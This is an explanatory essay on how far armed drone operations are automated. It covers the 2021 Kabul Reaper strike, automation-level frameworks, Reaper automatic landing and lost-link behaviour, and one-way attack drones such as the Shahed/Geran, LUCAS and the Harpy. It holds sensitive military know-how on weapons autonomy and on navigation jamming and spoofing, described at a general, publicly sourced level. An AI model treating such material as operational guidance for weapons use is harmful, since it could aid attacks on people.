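# How much of an armed drone operation is automated?

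## What does it mean for an armed drone to be automated?

An armed drone is an aircraft with nobody on board that either carries a weapon or is itself a weapon. Armed forces use drones to watch an area and to find and attack people, vehicles and buildings. Some drones are flown by a crew on the ground through a data link, while others follow a route entered before launch. All of them rely on automation, meaning that a machine does something a person would otherwise do, but how much they rely on it varies between drones and between tasks within a single flight.

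A strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 illustrates the tasks involved. General Kenneth McKenzie, whose command was responsible for the strike, gave a timeline of it at a briefing that U.S. Central Command (2021) published. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides this kind of attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

Finding means detecting something that may be a target. Intelligence reports had linked a compound in Kabul to ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, and warned of an attack with a white Toyota Corolla. As many as six MQ-9 Reapers, large American drones, watched the compound that morning. At 8:52 a white Corolla drove in.

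Fixing means establishing what the object is and exactly where it is. US forces knew where the car was all day but were wrong about what it was. Shortly after 11:19, as three men unloaded bags and jugs at another address, a report arrived that an ISIS-K cell leader was dropping off supplies. The address turned out to include the office of an aid group, Nutrition and Education International. The strike cell, a team based in Qatar according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, kept checking the car's movements against incoming intelligence and became more confident in its mistaken identification.

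Tracking the Corolla took about eight hours. In the target step, planners decide what effect they want, pick a weapon and obtain approval. Here they picked a single Hellfire missile with its fuse set to detonate inside the car, and they struck while the car was stationary. Engaging means confirming the target as hostile, passing the order to the operator and firing. According to JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report on failed Afghanistan drone* (2023), a Reaper had approval to fire the missile. The missile hit at 4:53 p.m., two minutes after the car reached its last stop.

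The next step was assessment. After reports of civilian casualties, the cell reviewed its footage and made out a few partly hidden figures moving in the compound. McKenzie concluded that the strike had killed as many as ten civilians, up to seven of them children, and that the car probably had nothing to do with ISIS-K.

The operation was clearly more automated at some stages than at others. Electronic sensors collected the pictures, but people had decided which compound to watch. People also judged what the car was and approved the attack. After launch, the missile steered itself. McKenzie's chronology gives only sightings and times, so it doesn't show how much software helped at each stage.

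The serious error in the 29 August 2021 strike in Afghanistan was one of judgment. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) was based on interviews with 29 people, 22 of them directly involved in the strike. Its lead investigator blamed "confirmation bias and communications breakdowns", according to The Intercept (2021). A better autopilot would not have affected these problems, but software that analysed the video might have reduced them or made them worse.

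The six steps are a way of sorting tasks, and the doctrine allows planners to run them in parallel. It also notes that an armed drone that detects a target itself can find and fix it almost at once, and may not need lengthy approval before it engages. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) traces the list to a 1996 speech in which the Air Force chief of staff predicted that it would become possible to find, fix or track, and target anything moving on the Earth's surface; "engage" and "assess" were added later.

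### Three classes of drone

The Reaper is a remotely piloted aircraft, a type of reusable drone that a ground crew commands through a data link. The crew works throughout the flight, and the drone returns afterwards.

First-person-view drones are small and cheap. A pilot steers the drone using the feed from its camera, and often strikes by crashing it into the target. One pilot may do in a few minutes what required a strike cell, a drone crew and a chain of approval in Kabul.

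One-way attack drones fly to a target, usually along a route set before launch, and destroy themselves when they hit it. Loitering munitions are also one-way weapons, but they can wait over an area before they attack. With both, people can do much of their work before launch, such as entering the target's coordinates. The degree of automation therefore depends on that earlier work and on what the weapon does by itself when it reaches the target, as well as on who controls it in flight.

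### Where the computing happens

The aircraft is only one part of a drone system. The U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet* (2020) lists several aircraft, a ground control station, a satellite link, spare equipment, and operating and maintenance crews. A pilot controls the aircraft and commands the mission, and a second crew member operates the sensors and weapons. One control station near the runway handles take-off and landing over a direct radio link, and a crew in the continental United States flies the rest of the mission by satellite.

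The uplink carries commands to the aircraft, such as a change of direction or altitude or an order to end the mission, and the downlink sends back live video and information on how the aircraft's systems are performing. PBS's *How Dumb Are Drones?*, an explainer from about 2013, points out that both are lost when the link fails. This condition, called lost link, can result from an equipment fault or enemy jamming.

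Software can run in three places. On board, it can fly the aircraft and process sensor data. In the control station, it turns the crew's inputs into commands and the incoming data into displays. It can also run in the centres that receive the downlink, where analysts and commanders watch the video and compare it with other intelligence.

Designers must weigh processing data on board a drone against sending it to the ground. *Automation in Military Operations* (2022), a briefing for the British Parliament by the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, explains that computing hardware takes up space and uses power, which reduces the range and agility of a battery-powered machine. But radio bandwidth is limited, high-resolution images fill it quickly, and an adversary can detect or block the transmission. Processing more data on board reduces the amount sent, but the drone then has to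 behave as expected while nobody monitors it.

The phrase "algorithms in the downlink computers" can describe only part of a drone's automation. Computers at the receiving end can sort video, match it with other reports, flag a vehicle and propose it as a target. They can affect the aircraft only if a command goes back up the uplink, and a satellite relay adds delay to the round trip. Functions that cannot wait for that trip, such as keeping the wings level in a gust, have to run on board, as do functions that must continue when the link is lost. Once released, a guided missile depends on its own seeker and computer. A one-way attack drone on a preset route could send no data down and still be highly automated.

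### Four functions, each with its own degree

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, faced this problem long before armed drones were common. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed a framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate and how far. They separated four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. A designer can automate each to a different degree.

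The best-known scale for degrees of automation is Sheridan's. *Current Advancements on Autonomous Mission Planning and Management Systems* (2020) describes its ten levels, which range from a machine under complete human control to one that needs no human input or approval. The levels in between matter most for weapons. At the lower of these, the computer offers several options or suggests a single one. Higher up, it acts once the operator approves, and higher still, it acts unless the operator vetoes the action within a limited time.

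A Reaper mission like the one over Kabul involves at least two jobs, flying the aircraft and attacking the car, and the four functions are automated to different degrees in each.

| Function | Flying the aircraft | Attacking the car |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Instruments measure position, height and speed | Cameras and other sensors collect images; people decide where to point them |
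| Analysing it | Software compares the aircraft's state with its intended course | The sensor unit can fuse its video streams; people judge what the car is |
| Choosing an action | The pilot sets the course, or a stored plan does | People choose the target and weapon and approve the strike |
| Carrying it out | Software moves the control surfaces | The crew releases the missile, which steers itself to a laser spot |

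Software could do nearly everything in the middle column, and the right-hand column would stay the same. A single figure for how automated a drone is would therefore mean very little, because it would average how automated the flying is with how automated the decision to kill is.

How work is divided between pilot and computer can affect the pilot's performance. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) compared manual control with two levels of automation. Under partial automation, the computer located and identified the target, while the pilot kept final control over weapon release. Tracking error was higher under manual control than under either level of automation. But pilots responded faster to a monitoring task under partial than under full automation, and the paper's conclusion was that pilots should keep the release decision. These experimental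 results do not show whether a pilot would notice that the computer had picked the wrong car.

Researchers also dispute how much models of this kind can predict. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to Kaber, agreed with him that existing models of types and levels of automation may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. They wanted the field to move from constrained artificial situations towards the problems that designers of real systems face. Their objection seems right. The four functions help to record who or what does each job, but they are a poor guide to how well people and machines will work together under pressure, partly because, as Parasuraman and colleagues themselves stressed, automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

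### Automatic, automated, autonomous

Careful writers distinguish between "automatic", "automated" and "autonomous". An automatic device gives a fixed response to a fixed trigger, as a thermostat does. An automated system carries out a set of tasks within limits set by people, which may take many steps and a lot of computing. An autonomous system works out its own course of action and can respond to situations that nobody programmed in advance. The last two definitions are close to those of the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, which warns that autonomy has no agreed definition and that writers sometimes use the key terms interchangeably.

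The same briefing describes the Reaper as the only armed drone "capable of autonomous flight" that Britain operated in 2022, while the U.S. Air Force calls it a remotely piloted aircraft. Both descriptions can be true, since one concerns what the flight software can do and the other concerns who commands the mission. Engineers also disagree about what counts as autonomy. A scale of drone autonomy by a researcher named Clough puts radio-controlled drones at level 0 and drones that "autonomously" execute a pre-planned mission at level 1. Yet an official at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, told PBS that autonomy means perceiving the environment, reasoning about it and adapting to it. The PBS article contrasts this with automation, the ability to follow a pre-programmed course. Clough's level 1 would not count as autonomy by that standard.

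Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, find no universally accepted test for a fully autonomous weapon. The definition they call the most commonly cited comes from a US directive that treats semi-autonomous weapons separately. It covers systems that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", however simple or sophisticated they are. A Reaper that flew itself across a continent but waited for a crew to pick the target would fall outside the definition, while a crude machine that attacked whatever matched a stored pattern could fall inside it.

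### In, on and out of the loop

Discussions of human control often describe the human as in, on or out of the loop. With a human in the loop, a person must act before the weapon is used. With a human on the loop, the machine proceeds by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene once the process has begun.

Research on automation uses finer categories. A 1995 scheme by Endsley and Kiris, which MITRE summarises, has five. In the first, the human does everything. In the second, the system suggests, and the human decides and acts. In the third, the system decides and the human concurs. In the fourth, the system decides and acts, and the human can only veto. In the fifth, the human does nothing. The fourth corresponds to being "on the loop" and the fifth to being "out of the loop". The first three all count as "in the loop", though the human's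 job is very different in each. The term covers both somebody who has studied a car for eight hours and chosen to attack it and somebody who presses a button to accept a target that software proposed a moment ago.

The labels work fairly well for a single decision but badly for a whole operation, which contains many decisions and may give the person a different role in each. For example, an operator could be in the loop when a drone fires a missile and out of the loop when it lands an hour later. For this reason, *Cooperative interface of a swarm of UAVs* (2008) sets authority task by task. In its example, a drone's landing can be fully automatic, with no possible intervention, or automatic with a veto, so that the operator can disconnect the autopilot and take over.

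The scheme doesn't cover some software. Hepworth and colleagues give the example of a program that merges data from many sensors into one picture for commanders. It doesn't recommend or decide anything, but it influences what commanders believe and therefore what they order. A commander who approves a strike based on that picture counts as in the loop, even if the picture is wrong.

A person's position relative to the loop can also change mid-flight without anyone choosing it. A person on the loop needs a working link to veto the drone's actions. If the link drops, that person is out of the loop until contact returns, even though the drone's software has not changed. A rule that the weapon must wait for approval is more reliable in that case, because no approval can arrive without a link.

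## How much of a remotely piloted drone's flight is automatic?

Software can now fly a Reaper from take-off to landing. People still steer it on the ground, decide where it goes in the air and supervise the rest. Automatic take-off and landing are fairly recent. For most of the Reaper's career, a pilot near the runway did both by hand, and software did much of the flying in between.

### The layers of automatic flight

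An autopilot works in layers. The lowest layer stabilises the aircraft. Sensors measure how far it has rolled or pitched, and a computer moves the control surfaces to correct it. The next layer holds a height, speed or heading that the pilot has set. The layer above that handles waypoint flight, in which the aircraft follows a list of positions on a map. It can also fly an orbit, circling a chosen point until somebody gives it another order. Each layer works through the one beneath it. To reach a waypoint, the computer calculates a heading, sets an angle of bank to turn onto that heading, and moves the control surfaces on the wings to hold the bank.

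*An Assessment of Pilot Control Interfaces for Unmanned Aircraft* (Williams, 2007) inventoried 15 systems from nine manufacturers and found that all of them already had waypoint control. It graded control of direction, height and speed separately, which fits how crews fly, since a pilot can leave one to the autopilot and keep control of another.

In some light aircraft, a cable connects the pilot's stick to the control surface. A Reaper pilot moves similar controls, but each movement reaches the aircraft as data over the uplink, and the onboard computer determines how the aircraft responds. The same lever position can therefore have different effects depending on how the station is configured and which autopilot mode is on.

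A 2012 crash in Nevada shows what can go wrong. U.S. Air Force investigators found that the pilot had flown to the training range on a series of autopilot modes, and that the throttle at the pilot's station was misconfigured. When the pilot switched off altitude hold with the lever somewhat short of fully forward, the engine received a command for reverse thrust. The pilot didn't recognise this, turned for home with what looked like an engine problem, and let the aircraft slow until it stalled. The pilot was in full control in the sense that nobody else was giving the aircraft orders, but the misconfigured throttle sent the engine a command the pilot didn't intend.

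### A sortie from taxi to landing

Taxiing is the least automated phase. The U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9—Operations Procedures* (2023), which binds Reaper crews, requires the pilot in charge to give the command before the engine starts. The pilot then follows the taxiway's centreline on camera at no more than 10 knots, and must stop if it goes out of sight. The sensor operator uses the targeting camera to watch for obstacles. If the aircraft must pass within 25 feet of an obstruction, people walk beside the wings. The same rules apply when the crew controls the taxiing aircraft over a satellite link.

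In a manual take-off, the pilot briefs the speeds at which to check the acceleration, raise the nose and leave the ground, then flies the take-off using those speeds. In an automatic take-off, the pilot only activates a pre-planned profile and monitors it, according to Rio Rosado's *556th TES successfully launch, land first Creech AFB ATLC test* (2021). In both cases, the sensor operator watches through a different camera from the pilot's.

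The manual lets a single qualified pilot operate the aircraft above 2,000 feet, with the sensor operator's seat empty, except during what it defines as critical phases. The autopilot can hold the height, speed and course, which the pilot changes as the mission requires. At least once an hour, the crew check the fuel, oil, electrical system, engine and data link. They also check the emergency mission, a stored route for the aircraft to fly if it loses contact.

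The second crew member returns for an attack. The manual treats the whole attack sequence, from the manoeuvre towards the target until the weapon hits, as a critical phase, and a sensor operator must operate the laser if the crew use one. The cruise, which has the most automatic flying, is therefore separate from the part of the mission in which people use the weapon.

The rules for landing by hand suggest how delicate it is. The pilot must be on a normal glide path by 200 feet. The crew must go around if the aircraft settles into a descent faster than 1,200 feet a minute below that height, or faster than 800 feet a minute below 50 feet. They must also go around if the aircraft bounces, or if the pilot's corrections start to make it pitch up and down.

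In an automatic landing, software flies the approach and touchdown while the sensor operator watches for the same deviations and calls a go-around if necessary. Local commanders may authorise automatic landings in zero visibility if the aircraft has a radar altimeter, which measures height above the ground. During an automatic take-off or approach in cloud, the manual forbids the pilot to switch the system off except for safety of flight or on instructions from air traffic control.

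### Why landing needed a crew at the airfield

Signal delay was the obstacle to landing a Reaper from another continent. A crew flying by satellite sees the aircraft as it was a moment ago, and their correction takes effect a moment later. In *SLR*, an Air Force article on satellite launch and recovery, Munguia gives this delay as the reason for using direct radio links in manual take-offs and landings, but does not say how long it is.

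The speed of light sets a minimum delay when a pilot controls a drone by satellite. A satellite in geostationary orbit, which stays above one point on the equator, is about 36,000 kilometres up. A command sent up to it and down to the aircraft travels at least 72,000 kilometres, which takes about 0.24 seconds. The picture showing the result takes as long to come back, so the total delay is nearly half a second, not counting computer processing. At 100 knots, an aircraft covers about 25 metres in that time, and if it is descending at 800 feet a minute, it drops more than six feet.

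A half-second delay hardly matters at cruising height. Near the runway, a pilot who sees no immediate response may correct again. Both corrections then take effect, and the aircraft swings too far, so the pilot steers it back the other way.

This is why the Air Force divided each Reaper mission between a crew near the runway and a distant crew, an arrangement it calls remote split operations. Munguia noted that most Reaper crews had never launched or landed the aircraft. The arrangement also restricted where the aircraft could go. When only a local crew can land it, the manual requires the pilot to calculate a point of no return, the last place on the route from which the aircraft has enough fuel to reach a base with such a crew.

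During an automatic landing, the onboard computer measures the aircraft's position and height and adjusts the controls itself, so quick corrections do not have to travel over the satellite link. The link carries only less time-sensitive traffic, such as the command to begin an approach and the pictures that let the crew supervise.

### From first automatic landing to routine use

General Atomics, the Reaper's manufacturer, announced in September 2018 that the Air Force had landed the current model automatically for the first time. An automatic take-off followed two days after the landing, and Shephard Media's *First auto-landing of MQ-9 Block 5* reported a plan to field the system in autumn 2019. According to Rio Rosado, operational test pilots did not try it until 26 February 2021, at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, after the Air Force's acquisition side had tested it in October 2020.

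Before the software could fly at Creech, a test officer and General Atomics had to design a flight pattern that would keep the aircraft clear of the mountains around the airfield. Rio Rosado calls adaptation to varied landscapes one of the truest tests of autonomy, but at Creech engineers adapted the pattern to the landscape. The software then followed that pattern, so this was automated flight in the ordinary sense.

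The system also needs reference points for the runway. At first the aircraft had to taxi along the runway while the crew marked these points electronically, so it could land automatically only where it had already been. Tests in July 2021 removed this restriction. According to Air Combat Command's *MQ-9 Agile Combat Employment* (2021), a crew at Nellis Air Force Base controlled a Reaper by satellite as it taxied and took off from Creech, 55.6 miles away. On the first day it flew to Cannon Air Force Base in New Mexico, using reference points the crew had taken from imagery in their control station. On the second day it flew to Holloman, also in New Mexico, where the crew surveyed the runway with the aircraft's targeting camera. Some of the crew had never handled a Reaper's takeoff or landing.

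That was a good test of whether the system could replace a specialised skill, but it was run by a squadron whose job is to test new equipment, at American bases that had agreed to help. Later exercises came closer to normal use. In 2022 the Air Force moved a Reaper from Hawaii to Guam and then to Palau. In July 2023 students landed two Reapers at Grand Forks in North Dakota, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite* reported that their training wing had never before flown a whole mission by satellite. The mission needed 10 maintainers on site, whereas earlier deployments had sent about 55, along with control stations and antennas. All of the wing's students then practised automatic take-off and landing in a simulator, but most qualified in live flight only after joining a squadron.

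The skill of taking off and landing by hand is now disappearing. The 11th Attack Squadron at Creech, which used to teach it to American and allied crews, flew its last sorties on the direct radio link on 22 May 2025 (OShea 2026, *11th ATKS officially becomes part of 25th ATKW*). By 13 October it was flying combat missions, and its crews were handling everything from start to landing by satellite. According to the 2023 manual, a future edition was expected to cover only automatic take-off and landing. Munguia reported a plan to end all manual take-offs and landings, with the date still to be set.

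A spokesperson for the training wing told the magazine that the automatic landing system still requires a human crew to ensure safety of flight. Munguia goes further and writes that crews supervise all flight and ground operations and "can intervene immediately" if something unsafe happens. An intervention by satellite, though, has the same delay that made landing by hand impractical. It should be fast enough to order a go-around from a few hundred feet, but it would probably be too slow to rescue a bad touchdown.

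### When the link fails

A Reaper's flight is most automatic when the link to its crew fails and the aircraft flies its emergency mission. The procedure for this begins well before the link fails.

1. While planning the flight, the crew prepare the emergency mission as a series of waypoints with a chosen start point. It normally leads back towards base.
2. During the flight they change the route to avoid bad weather, threats, high ground and restricted airspace, and send the new version to the aircraft. At low altitude they must update it continuously, because a start point on the wrong side of a hill could lead the aircraft into the hill.
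3. If the aircraft stops detecting the uplink, the software turns it towards the start point and then along the route. The crew run a checklist and try to restore contact.
4. On the way home, pilots delete waypoints that the aircraft has passed, until the whole route lies within direct radio range of the base, typically 70 nautical miles. A crew there can then take control without a satellite.

The crew writes this plan in advance. During an emergency mission, the software executes it with nobody in control, even if the crew chose badly. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* describes a malfunctioning MQ-9 that its crew left circling over water near a U.S. vessel shortly before its battery gave out. Investigators concluded that the crew could have saved the aircraft at any point before then by setting the emergency mission to return it to the launch and recovery site.

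Separate rules apply close to the ground, where a drone that loses its link has no time to fly to a start point. AFSOC, the Air Force's special operations command, investigated an accident in which the downlink failed while a pilot was correcting a drift to the left during take-off. The software continues a take-off without the pilot if the aircraft is moving faster than 50 knots and detects no uplink. It did so here, but the drift continued, and the Reaper ran off the runway, struck a sign and burned. An equivalent rule covers landing. In another accident, which cost $21.5 million, the uplink failed a few seconds after a Reaper touched down. According to the U.S. Air Force, a function called "high speed lost link logic" took over and set the engine automatically.

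A link can also fail in only one direction, which is in some ways worse than losing it completely. In February 2016, a crew was bringing home a Predator (the Reaper's smaller predecessor) with a weak engine when they stopped receiving usable data from the aircraft. They could no longer trust the figures on their displays. But U.S. Air Force investigators found that the aircraft never started its emergency mission and kept carrying out commands based on those figures.

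A month later another Predator crew lost contact in both directions and switched to a second control position. The link came back for about five seconds before the downlink failed again. The crew assumed that the uplink had failed too and that the aircraft was flying its emergency mission. But the uplink still worked, and the Predator was being "commanded in the blind", in the words of the U.S. Air Force report. Its software was following the settings at the second position, where the throttle was at idle and airspeed hold was on. With its engine idling, the aircraft could maintain its speed only by losing height, so it descended until it hit the ground. If the uplink had failed, the emergency mission would have started and might have saved the aircraft.

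A drone that loses all contact with its crew doesn't always return to base. In 2017, a Predator was flying normally at 13,000 feet, about 16 hours into its mission, when its crew lost both video and control. They never restored the link, and more than a year later the aircraft's location was still unknown, according to Aviation Today's *Lost Satellite Link Caused 2017 MQ-1B Mishap, Air Force Accident Report Finds* (2019).

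### Weapons during lost link

Public rules contain little about what happens to weapons when a drone loses its link. The Reaper manual's chapters on attacking ground targets and on emergencies give no instructions for missiles on board an aircraft in that situation. They do require a crew with live weapons to keep both the master arm switch and the trigger off until they intend to fire, and to positively identify the target before firing.

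Those commands come from the control station, so a new trigger command cannot reach the aircraft if the uplink is down. The manual describes the emergency mission in terms of navigation. It seems reasonable to infer that a Reaper with a lost link carries its weapons along the route without using them, but a rule about weapons release during lost link would more likely appear in the Air Force's separate munitions manual for the Reaper.

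One published U.S. Air Force rule warns that a momentary break in the communications link could switch the laser that marks targets for attack from its low-risk training mode to the real one. Crews who notice a break must make the laser safe and reset it. Nothing in the rule suggests that a break could fire a missile.

If only the downlink is lost, the crew can no longer see anything, but their commands may still get through, as happened with the two Predators. In principle, that could include a command to release a weapon. The requirement to identify the target stands in the way, but it applies to the crew and not the software.

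### Protector, Global Hawk and the accident record

Britain has replaced the Reaper with the MQ-9B Protector, according to a minister's written answer to Parliament (Pollard, 2025, *Unmanned Air Systems*). Protector comes from the same manufacturer and could take off and land automatically from the start. Drone Wars, which campaigns against armed drones, calls this capability "autonomous" in *RAF's new armed drone given approval to fly freely over UK*, while the manufacturer refers to automatic take-off. In the manufacturer's 2019 demonstration of the MQ-9B, ground staff used a laptop for the checks up to engine start, then passed control by satellite to a distant crew. The crew taxied the aircraft to the runway and commanded its automatic take-off (Ball, 2019, *SATCOM Launch & Recovery Demonstrated for MQ-9B UAS*). This division of work is similar to that of the updated Reaper.

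The unarmed RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large surveillance aircraft, was automated much earlier than the Reaper and to a greater extent. It flies a programmed mission and taxis automatically, while a Reaper pilot still taxis by camera. Global Hawk pilots mostly select commands for the aircraft to carry out, but they can still lose it. On 6 August 2021, a Global Hawk began its final approach to Grand Forks 4,000 feet too high after a workstation had locked up. The pilot and an instructor didn't notice the height or select the proper commands, and another pilot was slow to cut a second control link. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *RQ-4 Pilot and Instructor Faulted in Crash that Destroyed $64 Million Drone* reports that the aircraft overshot the base and crashed nearly seven miles away.

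Accidents also happen when pilots fly by hand. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a Reaper take-off in which the sensor operator failed to call out that the aircraft had reached 78 knots, the speed for raising the nose. When a warning then appeared, the sensor operator called for the crew to abort. As the Reaper left the ground, the pilot told the sensor operator to cut the radio link. The aircraft never rose above 18 feet and came down hard enough to collapse all three landing gears.

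Such cases can't show whether manual or automatic landing is safer. That would take the number of accidents per landing for each method, under comparable conditions. General Atomics claimed in 2018 that automatic landing would increase safety, and it may well have, since the system removes some of the errors that the rules for manual landings are there to catch. But General Atomics sells the system, and it made the claim before the Air Force had used the system in normal operations.

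Automation has already increased the number of aircraft one person can look after. In 2026 Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Reaper* reported that a single operator can control up to three Reapers. The 2023 Reaper manual still called for a second person at the controls for every take-off, landing and attack, normally a sensor operator, though commanders could authorise named pilots to fill that seat. An operator with three aircraft in cruise can leave each one to its autopilot, but if two needed a decision at the same moment, one would have to wait.

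## Which armed drones fly without a pilot after launch?

After launch, a basic one-way attack drone always flies with nobody in control, whereas a Reaper does so only when its link fails. People choose the one-way drone's target and route before launching it, and cannot intervene afterward. Some Russian drones of this type now carry a live video link that lets a pilot take over in flight.

### The Shahed and the Geran

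The Iranian Shahed-136 is the best-known one-way attack drone. UNITED24 Media's *What Are Iranian Shahed Drones Capable Of* compares it to a slow cruise missile with a propeller. Russia received its first Shaheds in August 2022 and later began building its own version, the Geran, according to *From Shahed to Geran*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS.

In flight, a Shahed calculates its position from satellite signals and its own motion sensors, and an autopilot steers it along the stored route to the target's coordinates. OSMP, an online guide to munitions, states that nobody can pilot a basic Shahed remotely. The earliest Gerans couldn't send data back either, so their operators had to find out by other means whether the drones had hit their targets.

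This flight is fully automatic, but a person chose the target. The US definition of an autonomous weapon system would not cover such a drone, because it doesn't select targets. It flies to the coordinates it was given, regardless of what is there.

In *Networking the Shahed*, Hinz (2026) considers it a mistake to call the Shahed a loitering munition, as people often do. He uses that term for a drone with a camera and a two-way link, which let an operator attack a moving target. A traditional one-way attack drone can only hit a fixed target stored in advance. But because it needs no link to a ground station, it can fly hundreds or even thousands of kilometres, while most loitering munitions without a relay reach only several tens of kilometres.

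### Hours between choice and impact

A propeller-driven Geran flies at about 180 km/h, according to StrategyPage's *The Russian October Air Campaign In Ukraine* (2026), so it needs five hours to reach a target 900 km away. Ukraine's long-range drones cruise at about 150 km/h. AP's *Russia says it shot down record 1,336 Ukrainian drones in overnight attacks* (2026) reports that they hit a refinery in Omsk, about 2,500 km from the border. At that speed, the flight from the border alone takes almost 17 hours. Planners must choose the target before launch, so the time between choosing it and hitting it is longer than the flight.

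Jet engines are shortening the flight. CSIS gives the jet-powered Geran-3 a top speed of 300 miles per hour (about 480 km/h). At that speed, the 900 km flight would take less than two hours. Nearly 60% of the drones that Russia launched at Ukraine in the last full week of November 2026 were jet-powered, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*.

How much the time between launch and impact matters depends on the target. A refinery will still be there hours later, though a different shift may be at work. A truck park may have emptied, and a building that housed a headquarters when planners studied it may have other people in it. In Kabul, the strike cell misjudged what the car was, but it was watching the car and could have held fire until shortly before impact. The operators of a basic Shahed can't call it off after launch, even if they learn that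 the target is wrong. They have to judge beforehand who will be there when it hits, which is much easier for an ammunition depot than for an office block.

### Navigation without satellite signals

Russia and Ukraine both interfere with satellite navigation because long-range drones depend on it, as Militarnyi's *How Shahed Locks Onto Targets* explains. A receiver calculates its position by timing signals from several satellites, and those signals are very weak when they arrive. Jamming drowns them out with radio noise, while spoofing imitates them so the receiver calculates a false position.

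When the signals disappear, the drone can fall back on inertial navigation. Its sensors measure acceleration and rotation, and its computer uses these measurements to work out how the drone's speed has changed and how far it has travelled. Nobody can jam this, because it uses no outside signal. But small measurement errors accumulate. If the measured acceleration is wrong by a constant amount *a*, the position error after time *t* is roughly ½*at*². An error of 0.001 metres per second squared, about one ten-thousandth of gravity, puts the drone 45 metres off after five minutes and 180 metres off after ten.

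A short loss of satellite signals far from the target has little effect on accuracy, since the next good fix removes the error. Jamming close to the target is more effective. A Geran covers 30 km in ten minutes, so if it lost its signals 30 km from a power station, it would miss by 180 metres with the sensors in this example. In a city, it would probably hit something that nobody had chosen as a target.

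False satellite navigation signals (spoofing) can divert a drone whose autopilot is working correctly. If the signals place the drone two kilometres east of its real position, the autopilot steers it west to get back on course, and it ends up two kilometres west of the route. The computer can compare the satellite position with the one from its inertial sensors, but the inertial position becomes less accurate during the flight, so a disagreement doesn't show which is wrong.

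According to CSIS, a Ukrainian Air Force official claimed in early 2026 that electronic warfare could neutralise nearly half the Gerans launched in some night attacks. Russia has meanwhile fitted the drones with antennas that separate satellite signals from interference, and Hinz writes that analysts generally consider them effective.

A camera can also correct the drift. It photographs the ground, and the computer searches stored pictures with known coordinates for the best match. A match gives the drone's position without any satellite. This works best over distinctive ground that still looks like the stored picture, so it can fail in snow, in darkness or over open water.

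Drones made by Fire Point, a Ukrainian manufacturer, compare camera images with a map to make a final correction, the company's chief executive told UNN in *Without GPS and constant communication*. She said that a human should still make the final decision. There is less evidence that the Geran matches images to terrain. Defence24's *The transformation of the Geran-2 strike drones into a network-centred combat system* calls this plausible because some models carry low-resolution cameras, but the cameras could also be for reconnaissance.

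Terrain matching helps a drone reach the place a person chose. Software that compares the picture from the drone with stored images of vehicles can instead pick out an object to attack.

### When a pilot returns

In November 2023, a Geran drone was found in Ukraine with equipment for connecting to the mobile phone network. Ukrainian analysts thought the drone reported its location during the flight. If the reports stopped early, Russian operators could infer that air defences were near the last reported location and send later drones around them. Hinz finds no evidence that Russia has achieved sustained live control of the drones through the phone network.

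In mid-2025, Russia began fitting some Gerans with cameras and with radios that relay signals between drones. If one drone drops out, the signal can take another path as long as enough others are nearby. An operator can watch the video and redirect the drone live. CSIS calls the result a remotely piloted strike aircraft and a "fundamentally different weapon" from the 2022 version. The drone can still follow a programmed route for much of the flight, but a person can now choose the target at the end, which makes the newer Geran less automated in that respect than the old one.

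Hinz describes a strike on the Turkish cargo vessel *Cenk T* on 12 December 2025, and a reported hit on a moving train near Korosten, about 80 km from Belarus, later that month. A drone with only preset coordinates could not have followed the train.

A live pilot doesn't necessarily make the weapon safer for civilians. The pilot can break off the attack on seeing them, but can also hunt targets that a programmed drone would have missed. The pilot's link to the drone also gives Ukraine another signal to jam, and Hinz is unsure how well it will hold up. Losing the link doesn't necessarily end the attack, because some Gerans can steer themselves through the last phase after an operator has selected the target, according to an article by Amy McAuliffe in Salon.

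It is unclear how many Gerans have a pilot. CSIS writes that Gerans of all series were part of the radio network by early 2026. Hinz, writing in January, saw growing use but questioned how far the network could reach and how many drones it could handle at once. Anokhin (2026), in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, also found that a growing proportion had cameras and radios. He noted that these drones need trained operators, which may be one reason launches had stopped increasing. None of the three sources gives a figure for piloted Gerans.

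An adviser to Ukraine's president has since mapped the area at risk from jet-powered Shaheds under live control. It includes part of the Kyiv region, according to UNN's *Production of jet-powered "Shaheds" in Russia has exceeded the output of conventional* (2026). Outside the network's range, a Geran has to fly as programmed.

### LUCAS, the American copy

The United States has its own version of the Shahed-136, the Low-cost Unmanned Combat Attack System (LUCAS). A U.S. Navy ship launched one in the Arabian Gulf on 16 December 2025, as U.S. Central Command's *U.S. Navy in Middle East Employs Attack Drone at Sea* (2025) shows. The command confirmed that LUCAS was first used in combat on 28 February 2026, in American strikes on Iran, according to Defense News' *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone* (2026). A spokesman declined to tell DefenseScoop how many it had used.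 Iran sent thousands of drones along preset paths in the same conflict, according to CSIS's *Shahed-131 and 136*.

Defense News calls LUCAS "autonomous" and DefenseScoop calls it a loitering munition. Hinz reports that it carries a satellite terminal that can handle large amounts of data over practically any distance. A crew with such a link could redirect the drone deep inside Iran or call off its attack. Central Command has publicly confirmed that LUCAS was used, but not whether anyone was controlling it when it hit.

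### The Harpy chooses among radars

The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), attacks air-defence radars and is much older than the Geran. Wikipedia's *IAI Harpy* dates the drone's first flight to 1989, which is hard to reconcile with the "over 40 Years" of field experience that IAI's *HARPY* (2025) claims.

People choose the area the Harpy searches and the type of radar signal it looks for. The drone flies there and circles, and if its seeker detects a matching signal, it dives at the source. It can wait for up to nine hours and attack without human supervision, according to CEPA, a think tank. Its manufacturer, IAI, advertises that customers can launch it without knowing beforehand where the target is.

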